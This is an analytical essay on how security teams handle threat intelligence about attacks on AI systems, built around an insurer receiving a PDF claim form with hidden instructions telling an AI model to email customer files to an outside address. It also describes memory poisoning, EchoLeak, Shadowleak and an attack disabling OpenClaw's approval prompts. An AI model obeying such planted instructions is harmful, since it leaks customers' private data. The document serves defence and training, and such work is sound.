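Suppose an insurer's security operations centre receives a record about a malicious claim form. The form is a PDF with hidden instructions for any AI assistant that reads it to email the customer's file to an outside address. The record contains the hidden instructions, the address's domain name and a link to the ATLAS entry on indirect prompt injection. The insurer's assistant reads claim forms and answers customers by email, so the attack could work there, but the centre doesn't know that yet.

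### Import and duplicates

The insurer's software collects the record from the producer's server and adds the domain name to a watchlist. STIX, the standard format for these records, has no object for a prompt, so the hidden text probably goes into a description field that scanners don't read.

If the insurer subscribes to several feeds, the same attack may arrive more than once. Software can merge identical domain names easily, but merging the prompts is harder if one researcher published the full text and another shortened or translated it. The merged record should still list every producer, because three separate sightings, unlike three copies of one blog post, suggest that an attack is spreading.

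When two feeds list the same address, it can be hard to tell whether one copied the other or both found it independently. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of network addresses and found that 93% of one feed's addresses also appeared in a larger one. The larger feed had published most of the shared addresses first, but the smaller feed could still have found them independently.

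### Matching the record to AI systems

The centre next has to work out whether the attack could affect the insurer. For an ordinary software flaw, an analyst looks up the product and version number. For the claim form attack, the analyst needs to know which assistants read documents from outsiders, and which of those can send email.

A useful inventory would therefore list each model and agent with its version, the source of its files, the material it reads, the tools and accounts it can use, and the person responsible for it. Ordinary software inventories mostly list installed programs, so they can easily miss a model file in a data folder, a chatbot that employees open in a browser, or an assistant that a supplier adds to a product the insurer already owns. Agents that employees install without approval, such as OpenClaw, are even harder to track.

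The available survey evidence is indirect because it doesn't measure inventories of AI systems. Chang and colleagues report from Cisco's own research that 69% of companies rank AI among their top IT budget priorities, but only 33% have a formal plan for managing its adoption and only 29% consider themselves fully equipped against AI threats. A company without a plan for adopting AI probably doesn't have a complete list of its AI systems either.

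Without an inventory, the analyst can either ask every department about its assistants, which takes days, or close the record as irrelevant. Closing it is tempting when hundreds of other records need review.

### From a technique to a detection rule

The insurer's ordinary tools can import the record's ATLAS link automatically. MITRE distributes the catalogue as a single data file and in STIX. MISP, an open-source platform for storing and exchanging threat intelligence, has a script that converts the STIX version into "clusters", or labels with explanations attached. An analyst can add the label for indirect prompt injection to the claim-form record, find other records with the same label, and send the labelled record to another organisation that uses MISP.

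Many analysts already use platforms like this. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations, ten of whom exchanged intelligence through platforms such as MISP. In May 2026 MISP's developers added relationships to ATT&CK alongside those to ATLAS, which should help teams that organise their alerts by ATT&CK. A team still needs to check the date of its ATLAS copy, since MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

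However, a security team can't detect an attack with an ATLAS label alone. For example, in a copy of MITRE's data converted for MISP, the entry on extracting a model's hidden instructions describes what the attacker does and why the instructions are valuable. Its other fields contain an identifier, two tactics, a platform name and a web link. The entry doesn't specify which log to search, what to search for or when to raise an alarm.

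Someone at the insurer has to make those decisions. A rule for the claim form might raise an alert whenever the assistant opens a document from outside the company and then, in the same conversation, emails anyone except the claimant. This rule would still work if the attacker reworded the hidden text or registered a new domain. But it would also flag legitimate emails to repair shops and doctors, so the insurer would have to add exceptions for them.

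A rule this detailed depends on the insurer's own software, so a public catalogue could hardly include it. Chang and colleagues don't even count attack procedures, the specific instructions and tools that attackers use, because there are so many and they change so quickly.

Having a rule for a technique also doesn't mean that a team can detect it reliably. Vasan and colleagues tested Sigma, an open library of detection rules for ordinary attacks, on reports of what 45 malware samples did inside an isolated computer. Sigma had rules for 61 of the 62 techniques in the reports, but found only 37 of the 254 examples of those techniques. The rules were at a disadvantage because they are written for Windows event logs, and the researchers had to convert the reports into that form. A Center for Threat-Informed Defense case study of 144 Sigma rules similarly concluded that the ATT&CK techniques listed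 for a rule don't show how well it detects them. A chart that marks an ATLAS technique as "covered" whenever a rule exists for it would be misleading for the same reason.

### Missing logs

The insurer's rule needs a record of each document the assistant opened and each tool it used. If the company logs only the assistant's final answers, it will see a polite reply to the claimant but not the second email. The email server may have a copy of that email, but an analyst would have to work out that the assistant sent it because of a PDF.

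MITRE's report on OpenClaw and the draft rules for SAFE both call for logs of agents' actions, but neither shows how many companies already keep them.

Some of the logs a security team needs may belong to another company, as in the Shadowleak attack on ChatGPT's research agent. Before buying an assistant, a customer can ask the supplier which actions it records and how quickly it will hand over the records.

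Full logs also create a risk. The insurer's logs would contain medical and bank account details, which thieves and lawyers suing the company would want. The insurer could reduce this risk by keeping tool calls for a year but full conversations for only a few weeks. But an investigator who learned of the attack after three months would then know that the assistant had sent the file and might not be able to find out why.

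### The arithmetic of false alarms

With good logs, the insurer could also run a detector on every prompt. Suppose its systems process 1,000,000 prompts a day and 10 of them are malicious. The detector catches 90% of malicious prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Share of alerts that are real: 9 / 10,009 ≈ 0.09%

About one alert in 1,100 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each one, a day's alerts take 834 hours, which is a full day's work for more than 100 people.

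Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more than catching more attacks. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false alerts, while catching all 10 malicious prompts would add only one true alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 111,000 harmless prompts.

The 1% false-alert rate may be optimistic. The lowest rate among four published prompt detectors in two public tests was 3.8%, which would mean 38,000 false alerts a day. The rate would probably be lower in practice, because the harmless prompts in those tests tend to resemble attacks more than a customer's question about a broken windscreen does. The real number of malicious prompts is also unknown. If there were 1,000 a day instead of 10, the original detector would produce 900 true alerts and still about 10,000 false ones.

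In one ATLAS technique, an attacker floods a machine-learning system with junk data to increase the number of detections and waste analysts' time.

The insurer could instead alert staff only when a suspicious prompt leads to a risky tool call, such as sending a file outside the company, deleting data or running a program. Suppose 5,000 prompts a day lead to such a call, including 8 of the 10 malicious ones, and the detector's error rates stay the same.

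| | Alerts on any prompt | Alerts only with a risky tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts considered | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Malicious prompts among them | 10 | 8 |
| Attacks caught | 9 | About 7 |
| False alerts | About 10,000 | About 50 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 8 |
| Time to check them all | 834 hours | Under 5 hours |

The insurer catches two fewer attacks but can now have one person check every alert. The detector hasn't improved, but malicious prompts are much more common among the 5,000 than among the million.

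The error rates might change in practice. A customer's request to forward a file to a solicitor resembles an injected instruction, so the detector could make more mistakes on such prompts. A false alarm rate of 5% would produce about 250 false alerts a day, which a small team could still manage.

The narrower alerts miss attacks that don't need a risky tool, such as hidden text that makes the assistant recommend paying a fraudulent claim. The insurer would need another check for those, perhaps a person's approval for large payments. An alert that reaches an analyst after the assistant has sent the email is too late to protect the customer's file, so the software should hold the email until somebody has checked it.

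### Triage and ownership

An alert now arrives at 2 a.m., and an analyst has to triage it, which means deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. The analyst can see that the assistant tried to send a customer's file to an unfamiliar address, but may not know whether that is sometimes legitimate. The machine-learning team that built the assistant would know, but may have nobody on duty at night. The claims department depends on the assistant and may object if the analyst turns it off.

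Unclear responsibilities can slow a response, as they reportedly did with Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak. The insurer could avoid much of the delay by recording in its inventory who can pause each assistant, and by letting the analyst on duty pause one for a few hours without asking.

The analyst then checks the log for the cause. If the assistant had just opened a claim form containing the hidden text from the feed, the alert is real. The centre can block the domain, search for other forms with similar text and check whether the assistant sent any earlier emails to the same address.

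The insurer should also tell the feed's producer what it found. Other subscribers would benefit from even a short report that the attack is still in use, that the wording has changed or that the domain belongs to a harmless company. But companies are much more willing to collect intelligence than to share it. Vasan and colleagues cite a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats and only 17% shared intelligence. In their own survey, 17 of the 18 practitioners worried about exposing private information when they shared. The insurer has the same worry because its evidence is a customer's claim.

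### How good ordinary feeds are

A producer that received such reports could estimate how accurate its feed was. Most customers have little other evidence of a feed's accuracy, because independent measurements are rare. The best ones cover ordinary feeds and are a useful baseline for feeds about attacks on AI.

Li and colleagues compared their 47 address feeds and eight file-hash feeds, using data collected mainly between December 2017 and July 2018. They estimated coverage with an internet "telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Ordinary users have no reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that contacts many of them is probably scanning the internet for targets. The telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months. The feeds that claimed to list scanners contained less than 2% of these addresses, and only about 10% of the larger scanners.

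The address feeds also contained obvious mistakes. Thirty-three of them listed at least one address that internet traffic couldn't have reached in the previous week, although some spam feeds may include such addresses deliberately. Some feeds listed addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. A company that automatically blocked GitHub would cut its developers off from much of the software they use. The hash feeds had fewer such problems. Under 1% of their entries matched known software, but a few feeds listed standard programs such as the Windows calculator.

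Most scanner feeds listed an address one to three days after the telescope first detected it, and the slowest took almost nine. By then, an attacker may already have abandoned the address.

Li and colleagues mainly studied free and cheap feeds. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, examined two leading vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those attackers appeared in both feeds. When both vendors listed an indicator, one listed it about a month after the other. That delay is less certain because it is based on only 44 shared indicators.

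Overlap depends on which feed a customer already has. If A is the current feed and B is the one on offer, the share of B that would be new to the customer is:

new share = (indicators in B but not in A) / (all indicators in B)

In a comparison of the two vendors' feeds over five months, 13% of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second's feed, but only 1.3% of the second vendor's indicators appeared in the first's. A customer of the second vendor who also bought the first vendor's feed would therefore find 87% of the added indicators new, while a customer of the first vendor who added the second's feed would find 98.7% new.

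With an overlap of only 2.5% to 4.0%, a second feed is almost entirely new, which if anything suggests that paid feeds would add substantial coverage. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) instead cites the figure as a sign that paid feeds would add little to the public sources it measured. The low overlap is also worrying because, if both vendors are tracking the same attackers, each must be missing much of what the other finds.

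### How customers judge a feed

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Few of them measured coverage or delay. A research manager described the evaluation as "just a feeling of the analysts". Only three of the 14 mentioned price.

The customers interviewed cared most about their analysts' time. One head of a security operations centre said that a paid feed had negative value, because its alarms took time to investigate and were mostly false. Another interviewee tended to ignore a source that emailed constantly but would probably look into a message from one that emailed twice a year. They preferred small, carefully selected feeds and worried little about what those feeds missed.

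The false-alarm arithmetic makes this preference reasonable, but a feed that never raises an alarm also gives analysts no false alarms to check. One bank used a better test: it asked four vendors about an attacker it had already investigated. One vendor knew nothing, one was wrong and two were right. The bank repeated the test a few times and then chose those two. A company that has investigated a prompt injection could test AI feeds the same way.

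It isn't clear whether anyone has measured feeds about attacks on AI the way Li and Bouwman measured ordinary feeds. The nearest evidence is narrower. HiddenLayer used professional judgment to rate public prompt collections, and 0DIN's researchers tested how much their own feed improved one detector. Newer measurements still concern ordinary threats. *TIBlender* (2026), for example, compares six public feeds with a system that monitors social media. The system was first to find 18.7% of the 1,126 indicators that appeared in both, so the public feeds were usually at least as fast.

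A similar study of AI feeds would be difficult. Researchers can match addresses exactly, but two jailbreaks can use the same idea in different words, so the measured overlap would depend on how similar jailbreaks had to be to count as a match. Researchers also have no equivalent of the telescope. The closest would be a large model developer's logs, which contain private conversations.

AI feeds may still be worth having. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied the blocklist of a large threat-sharing community. Existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of its domains when they were added, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. Sharing apparently added the most on a new subject that existing systems hadn't caught up with, and attacks on AI may be another.

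### Language models as readers of threat intelligence

A language model could do some of the reading and then summarise a long record, suggest an ATLAS label or pick out the domain to block. Only three of the 18 practitioners in Vasan and colleagues' survey used language models to analyse logs for threat intelligence, and 16 doubted that AI could filter raw logs reliably.

Vasan and colleagues tested three models on this kind of work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are commercial, while GLM 5.2 is a model a company can run on its own computers. In the first two tests, each model listed the malicious indicators and ATT&CK techniques in the 45 malware reports. In another test, each model turned an analyst's findings about four intrusions into STIX files, linking each program to its techniques and file hashes.

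| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators found, out of 1,472 | 365 | 363 | 461 |
| False indicators | 105 | 145 | 451 |
| Techniques found, out of 254 | 227 | 201 | 186 |
| False techniques | 161 | 102 | 74 |
| Correct links found, out of 38 | 34 | 38 | 38 |
| False links | 14 | 29 | 35 |

The models found only 25% to 31% of the indicators. They tended to report indicators that looked malicious and overlook ordinary-looking ones, such as a file the malware had changed inside a legitimate program's folder. Many of the missed indicators were nearly identical paths, so the models probably missed a smaller share of the distinct behaviours.

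They were much better than Sigma at recognising techniques, but their errors were hard to predict. All three missed masquerading, in which malware is disguised as something harmless, in every one of the 21 reports that contained it. They also named techniques for which a report had no evidence.

The false links may be the most dangerous errors, because every STIX file the models produced was valid and the recipient's software would have accepted it. Nearly half of GLM 5.2's links were wrong. An analyst who trusted a false link could attribute a file hash to the wrong program and investigate the wrong attack.

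The models correctly sorted 19 of 21 programs into malware and legitimate tools that an attacker had misused. The distinction helps in triage, because a company can block malware at once but may need a legitimate tool for its own work.

The models could also help the insurer share its findings, with supervision. The researchers added 92 identifying details of invented victims to four incident reports and asked the models to remove them. When the instructions put privacy first, Claude Opus 4.8 removed all 92 and only one detail it should have kept, while GPT-5.5 removed 91 but also 50 harmless details. When the instructions put the report's usefulness first, Claude Opus 4.8 left in 8 identifying details and GPT-5.5 left in 10. Sending the original report to a commercial model would disclose the victim's identity to another company, so the researchers see a strong case for running a model like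 GLM 5.2 in-house.

These tests mostly measure how well models write records from raw evidence. Reading a finished record should be easier, because an analyst has already picked out what matters. For now, a security team could sensibly let a model sort and summarise incoming records, and have a person check anything that would block traffic or go to another organisation.

Records about attacks on AI carry an extra risk that the tests didn't cover, because the tests used evidence from ordinary attacks. The insurer's record contains text written to make an AI assistant send an email, and a model that reads the record could follow the instructions in that text. The model that sorts the feed should therefore have no access to email, customer files or the centre's blocking tools.

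## Why staff training falls behind

Many security staff trained before AI assistants existed, so they may not have learned that an assistant can obey instructions hidden in a PDF. An insurer's analyst needs to know this to make sense of an alert caused by such an attack. Courses now cover this kind of attack, but they take months to write and stay in use for years, while the list of known attacks keeps growing.

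### What security staff know

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. Most of the organisations' machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems, according to a summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). The organisations should have been among the better prepared, because they had fairly mature machine-learning projects, 18 had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Kumar and colleagues warn that their sample, which included no startups, may not represent industry as a whole.

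Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that practitioners' prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they saw the threats. This is a problem for any survey that asks staff what they don't know. Someone who has never heard of a backdoored model won't report being unable to find one, and a team that has just taken a good course may report more gaps than before.

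Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they are mainly useful as history. Three organisations that sell training or certificates publish large surveys of security staff. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) has by far the largest sample. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) mostly reports the views of managers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* reports the 2026 results of the third survey, which is run by ISACA, a professional body for auditors and security managers.

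| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, July–August 2025 | 16,029 security staff and managers | Skills the team needs | 41% named AI and 36% cloud security |
| SANS Institute, 2026 | 947 people, 72% of them security leaders | Whether "not having the right staff" or "not enough staff" is the bigger problem | 60% chose the right staff and 40% enough staff |
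| ISACA, 2026 | More than 1,800 security professionals | Whether the organisation has practised responding to AI incidents | 71% had not, probably counting only European respondents |

ISC2's figure of 41% covers both using AI and protecting it. When ISC2 asked which AI skills security professionals need, 42% named using AI to detect and respond to threats, while 35% named defending AI models from attack. A team could report a serious need for AI skills when it mostly wants help using its new AI tools.

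SANS made managers pick one of two problems, even if their teams were excellent, so the answers don't support its announcement that 60% of organisations "say their teams lack the right skills". They do show which problem managers consider worse, and that this view has shifted, since the split a year earlier was only four points. SANS also found that 54% of organisations had AI policies on paper and 38% gave staff comprehensive AI security training. These figures are more useful because they describe what organisations have done, although managers may disagree about what counts as comprehensive.

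Infosecurity Magazine gives ISACA's 71% figure without naming a region, but the same figure appears in *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink*, an ISACA press release about European staff. In India, 49% of organisations had run no such exercises, according to The New Indian Express' *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans*. ISACA's examples of what to rehearse include phishing written with AI and employees' misuse of chatbots, so a company could run several exercises without practising against prompt injection.

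Among Indian respondents, the share who named "LLM SecOps" (keeping language models secure in daily use) as a skills gap rose by ten points to 34% in 2026. This may not reflect a real change, because only 147 Indians answered that year. If the 2025 sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly ten points.

Job advertisements avoid some of these problems because they show what skills employers are trying to hire, but the published figures are inconsistent. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that the share of cybersecurity advertisements in the G7 countries that ask for AI skills doubled in a year, from 14.2% to 28.5%. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) reports that the share of US advertisements that mention AI or machine learning at all barely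 changed, from 15.1% to 14.6%. More advertisements should mention AI than require it, so the two analysts must have collected quite different advertisements or counted them differently. US advertisements for "AI security engineers" rose by 268%, though such a large percentage increase can come from a small starting number.

Together, the surveys are good evidence that security managers want more AI skills and that many companies haven't practised for an AI incident, but we can learn little from them about what staff can do. Somebody would have to test that by giving analysts a poisoned model or a hostile PDF and watching how they handle it.

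### Two certificates in AI security

CompTIA, which certifies IT workers, launched an exam called SecAI+ on 17 February 2026. It recommends that candidates have at least three years of IT experience and two of security work. The syllabus (CompTIA, 2025) gives 40% of the exam to securing AI systems, 24% to using AI for security, and the rest to basic concepts and governance.

The syllabus covers a good range of attacks, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, data and model poisoning, model theft and attacks through suppliers. Candidates must also know how to use the ATLAS catalogue, which may be more useful than any list of attacks because they can later look up techniques that didn't exist when they took the exam.

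The syllabus covers agents less thoroughly. Candidates need to know how to control an agent's access, and the list of attacks includes "excessive agency" and badly designed plug-ins. But the syllabus doesn't name the poisoning of an agent's memory or tools. It mentions the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, only as something defenders can use, although attackers can use such a connection too. CompTIA warns that its lists aren't exhaustive, so a question about poisoned memory could still come up.

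Much of this lag comes from timing. An earlier version of CompTIA's syllabus was already circulating in July 2025, nearly seven months before the exam launched. MITRE added poisoned agent memory to ATLAS that September. CompTIA expects to retire the exam about three years after launch. Until then, it can write new questions, but it says updated exams will follow the existing objectives.

The exam outline for ISACA's Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certificate will hardly ever need revising, because it doesn't name any type of attack. The certificate is for people who already hold one of two established security management certificates. The outline divides 90 questions among governance (31%), risk (31%) and technologies and controls (38%), and lists 22 tasks, such as "Identify and assess the AI threat landscape". An employer can't tell from such a general outline whether a certificate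 holder knows about prompt injection.

When asked whether the exam will change as AI develops, ISACA says its exams test core knowledge "that will remain relevant for the foreseeable future" and gives no schedule for revisions. Holders must renew the certificate every three years through continuing education, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*. Continuing education may keep holders up to date, depending on the courses they choose, but it doesn't update the exam.

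Other certificates are further behind. ISC2 was still developing its own in October 2026, as Poireault (2026) reports in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*. Singapore will start a two-year trial of a new accreditation scheme in the second quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Business judgement, AI proficiency key as cyber defender roles evolve*. The scheme is supposed to cover how to notice when somebody has manipulated an AI system and fix it safely.

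| Date | Training | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | Microsoft publishes the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot |
| July 2025 | An early SecAI+ syllabus is in circulation | |
| 19 August 2025 | ISACA launches AAISM | |
| September 2025 | | ATLAS gains entries on agents' memory, settings and stored credentials |
| January–February 2026 | | Researchers demonstrate four attacks on OpenClaw |
| 17 February 2026 | CompTIA launches SecAI+ | |
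| October 2026 | ISC2 is still developing its certificate | ATT&CK gains entries on prompt injection |
| Early 2029 | CompTIA expects to retire SecAI+ | |

MITRE's report on OpenClaw came out eight days before CompTIA launched its SecAI+ exam, so CompTIA could hardly have included it. The bigger problem is that people may still be taking the same exam in early 2029.

### How far behind a course falls

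A simple model gives a rough idea of the effect of these delays. Suppose a catalogue of attacks gains g entries a month. Course authors choose the content, spend L months writing the course, and revise it every T months after that.

On the first day of teaching, the course lacks the g × L entries that appeared while the authors were writing. On the last day before a revision, it lacks g × (L + T). If students enrol at a steady rate, the average student is halfway between the two:

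average number of missing entries = g × (L + T/2)

For SecAI+, L is at least seven months and T is about 36 months. The ATLAS catalogue's growth puts g at about 0.7 techniques a month from June 2021 to September 2025 and about 4.4 a month from then until May 2026.

Older rate: 0.7 × (7 + 18) ≈ 18 missing techniques

Recent rate: 4.4 × (7 + 18) ≈ 110 missing techniques

The second answer is larger than the whole catalogue of 101 techniques in May 2026 because the formula assumes that MITRE keeps adding techniques at the recent rate for years. The table compares SecAI+ with three invented schedules.

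| Schedule | L (months) | T (months) | Missing at 0.7 a month | Missing at 4.4 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAI+ | 7 | 36 | 18 | 110 |
| Same course, revised every year | 7 | 12 | 9 | 57 |
| Quarterly update, written in a month | 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Monthly briefing, written in two weeks | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Revising a course more often helps much more than writing it faster. Halving the writing time for SecAI+ would reduce the larger figure only from 110 to about 95, while revising the course yearly would reduce it to 57.

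The model overstates the problem in some ways. New entries in MITRE's catalogue aren't always new attacks. If a security team needed only a quarter of the new techniques, the average student would lack about 28 useful ones. Teachers can also add recent examples without waiting for a new syllabus.

In other ways the model underestimates how far training falls behind. It counts only the techniques students lack on the day they take the course. At the recent rate, someone who passed a year ago has missed another 53 techniques unless they learned about them elsewhere. The figure for L is a minimum, because CompTIA must have started work before July 2025. The model also counts a technique only once MITRE publishes an entry for it, which can be long after someone first used the attack.

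The 110 therefore shouldn't appear in a budget request as a measured fact. The comparison between schedules is more reliable because g multiplies every row equally, so a wrong value for g wouldn't change the order of the schedules.

### Why the subject changes so quickly

New kinds of product probably do the most to make a course out of date, because they make new attacks possible. Memory poisoning, for example, became possible only when chatbots gained memory. Nearly all of the entries that MITRE added in September 2025 concern agents, and OpenClaw went from obscurity to a huge following in about two weeks, far less time than it takes to write a course. In ISC2's study, 21% of respondents said their IT departments adopted new technology before the organisation had the skills to secure it. SC Media cites a Cisco survey in which 49% of employers struggled to find junior candidates with hands-on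 experience of AI agents, and few people can have that experience when the products are so new.

The volume of published research is less alarming than it looks. The references that Vassilev and colleagues counted come to over 250 a month, more than any instructor could read. But the ATLAS catalogue gained less than one technique a month over roughly the same years, so most of that research didn't add a new method that MITRE thought defenders should know about. The volume mainly burdens the people who pick out the important papers. A course author can rely on their selections, though this adds some delay.

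Silent updates to models can also make an existing lesson wrong. A trainer might build an exercise around a jailbreak, and the developer might then retrain the model before the class meets. The students would see the attack fail and might conclude that the model is safe. Flaw reports have the same problem, though that is only indirect evidence about classrooms. A trainer can mostly avoid this by running the exercise on a downloaded model that nobody else can change.

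Attackers' use of AI gets the most attention. SC Media mentions a spying campaign run with Anthropic's Claude and a fully autonomous ransomware operation documented by the security company Sysdig. AI seems to help attackers work faster, but there is less evidence that it gives them new methods. The accounts that Anthropic banned used much the same techniques throughout the year. If that pattern holds, attackers' use of AI is a reason for staff to practise responding quickly, but it adds fairly little to what a course has to cover.

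### Is the gap overstated?

Some researchers think the academic literature makes attacks on AI look more sophisticated than they usually are. Apruzzese and colleagues expressed this view in the title of their paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". A gradient here measures how each small change to an input would shift a model's answer, and researchers use gradients to find tiny changes that fool the model. Apruzzese and colleagues worked with people from industry and couldn't identify a real attacker who used gradients this way, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

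*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that watch network traffic for intruders. An attacker normally can't see inside such a system or send it test inputs. They also can't freely adjust one feature of the traffic, because the features depend on one another. It is much easier to make a simple change blindly and hope it works. The criminals who got past a phishing detector by cropping and blurring images did much the same thing.

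This is a good reason to leave most of the mathematics out of a course for security analysts, but not to leave out the attacks. An attacker can write a prompt injection in plain English, without using gradients, but an analyst who has never heard of the technique will still miss it. Failing to find sophisticated attackers is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an attack that fools a detector doesn't raise an alarm.

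*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared the attacks that researchers study with the way companies use AI. It suggests that practitioners may worry little about attacks because companies gave outsiders little access to their models, which kept the attack surface small. That was a reasonable conclusion in 2023, but it applies much less well to an assistant that reads strangers' emails, since EchoLeak required only one email.

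ISC2's respondents reported more attacks than you would expect from either argument. In the previous year, 11% said they had encountered data poisoning and 9% the theft of a model. If everyone in the sample answered, 11% is about 1,760 people, but several of them may work for the same company, and ISC2 didn't verify their answers. Respondents at small organisations were also more likely to report an AI-related security event than those at very large ones (70% compared with 52%), possibly just because people in a small company hear about everything that happens there. We can't work out the number of attacks from these percentages, and they don't refute Apruzzese and colleagues, since poisoning and theft don't always require gradients either.

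The better argument for calling the gap overstated is that a few principles cover many attack techniques. An analyst who understood the four principles below, but had read about none of the attacks on OpenClaw, would have been reasonably well prepared for most of them.

| Principle | Attacks it helps against | What staff still need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Give a system only the access it needs | Theft of emails or files through an assistant | Which accounts and tools a new product uses |
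| Treat anything a model reads as a possible instruction | EchoLeak, the malicious claim form, hostile web pages | New places where text can enter, such as saved memories |
| Don't open programs from strangers | Malicious model files, poisoned add-ons | Which files can contain programs |
| Keep safety settings out of the system's reach | The one-click attack that turned off OpenClaw's approval requests | Where each product stores those settings |

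Most security staff seem to think the basics still matter. In a July survey by ISC2 (2026), 62% said AI had not reduced the need for foundational security skills, and 26% said it had. ISACA's decision to test "core knowledge" depends on the same idea.

The argument doesn't hold for the last column of the table. Every security analyst knows not to run a stranger's program, but a sensible one could easily assume that a file full of numbers isn't a program. The principle only helps analysts who also know that a Pickle file can run commands. There are far fewer than 110 such facts, few enough to teach, but new ones keep appearing, and a course that stays the same for three years will miss some of them.

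So staff need to learn less than the number of missing catalogue entries suggests, but more than a syllabus of principles alone would cover. A company would do best to teach the principles thoroughly once and send out new facts as they emerge.

### Exercises and short updates

A lack of time restricts every kind of training. In SANS's survey, 60% of respondents considered workload the greatest barrier. In ISC2's, 28% said they didn't have enough time to stay current on security issues, and almost half felt exhausted from trying. If a manager responds by adding a week-long course, staff may not have time to attend. Only 28% of ISC2's respondents said their organisations addressed skills shortages by allowing time for professional development during working hours.

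A quarter of respondents said that their organisations encouraged staff to use free training from security vendors. This training is often up to date, because vendors can describe an attack the week they discover it, but they also have a strong incentive to focus on attacks that their own products stop.

Short updates have a clear advantage in the lag model because a monthly briefing leaves the average reader only about four techniques behind. Most companies wouldn't need all four. A company with no AI agents, for example, could skip nearly everything MITRE added in September 2025. A half-hour briefing each month takes six hours a year, which an overworked team might manage. However, the model only measures whether the material is current, not whether staff remember it or would recognise a real attack.

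Exercises should be better at that, because staff have to apply what they know. One popular kind is the capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* set out to test whether practitioners use these contests to learn about attacks on machine learning. Widespread use wouldn't prove that the contests are effective, though. They also mostly teach people to attack, whereas an analyst has to recognise an attack from logs that may be incomplete.

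ISC2's study offers weak evidence for learning by doing. In it, 69% of people who entered the profession through an internship or apprenticeship would recommend that route, compared with 61% of those who studied cybersecurity. But 67% of those who entered through certificates would recommend theirs, and only 3% of the sample had been interns or apprentices. The question also measures how people feel about their careers rather than how well they handle an attack.

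Staff may be getting less practice at work. SANS found that where AI had changed security roles, 32% of organisations had reduced the number of analysts in their security operations centres. Junior analysts have traditionally learned by investigating routine alerts, work that AI now does. ISC2's July survey is less worrying. About a third of respondents spent less time on hands-on work, a third spent more and a third saw no change.

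Until these methods have been fairly compared, companies can reasonably choose exercises that also test their systems and procedures. The insurer could send its own assistant a harmless claim form with hidden instructions and see who notices. This would train the analyst on duty and show whether the log recorded the document, whether the alert went off, and whether anyone knew how to pause the assistant. Even if the analyst learned nothing, the insurer could discover a problem such as a missing log before a criminal did. The practice scripts that MITRE's Secure AI project has begun to write could make such exercises easier to prepare.

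The insurer could also run a small trial. Half of its analysts would take a course, and the other half would get a short exercise every month. Six months later, both groups would face an attack that neither had seen, and the insurer would record how many people recognised it and how long they took. With only ten analysts, the result would prove little. If four of the five people in one group recognised the attack and two of the five in the other did, the difference could easily be due to chance. Several insurers would have to run the same trial and pool their results, perhaps through the ISAC they already belong to.
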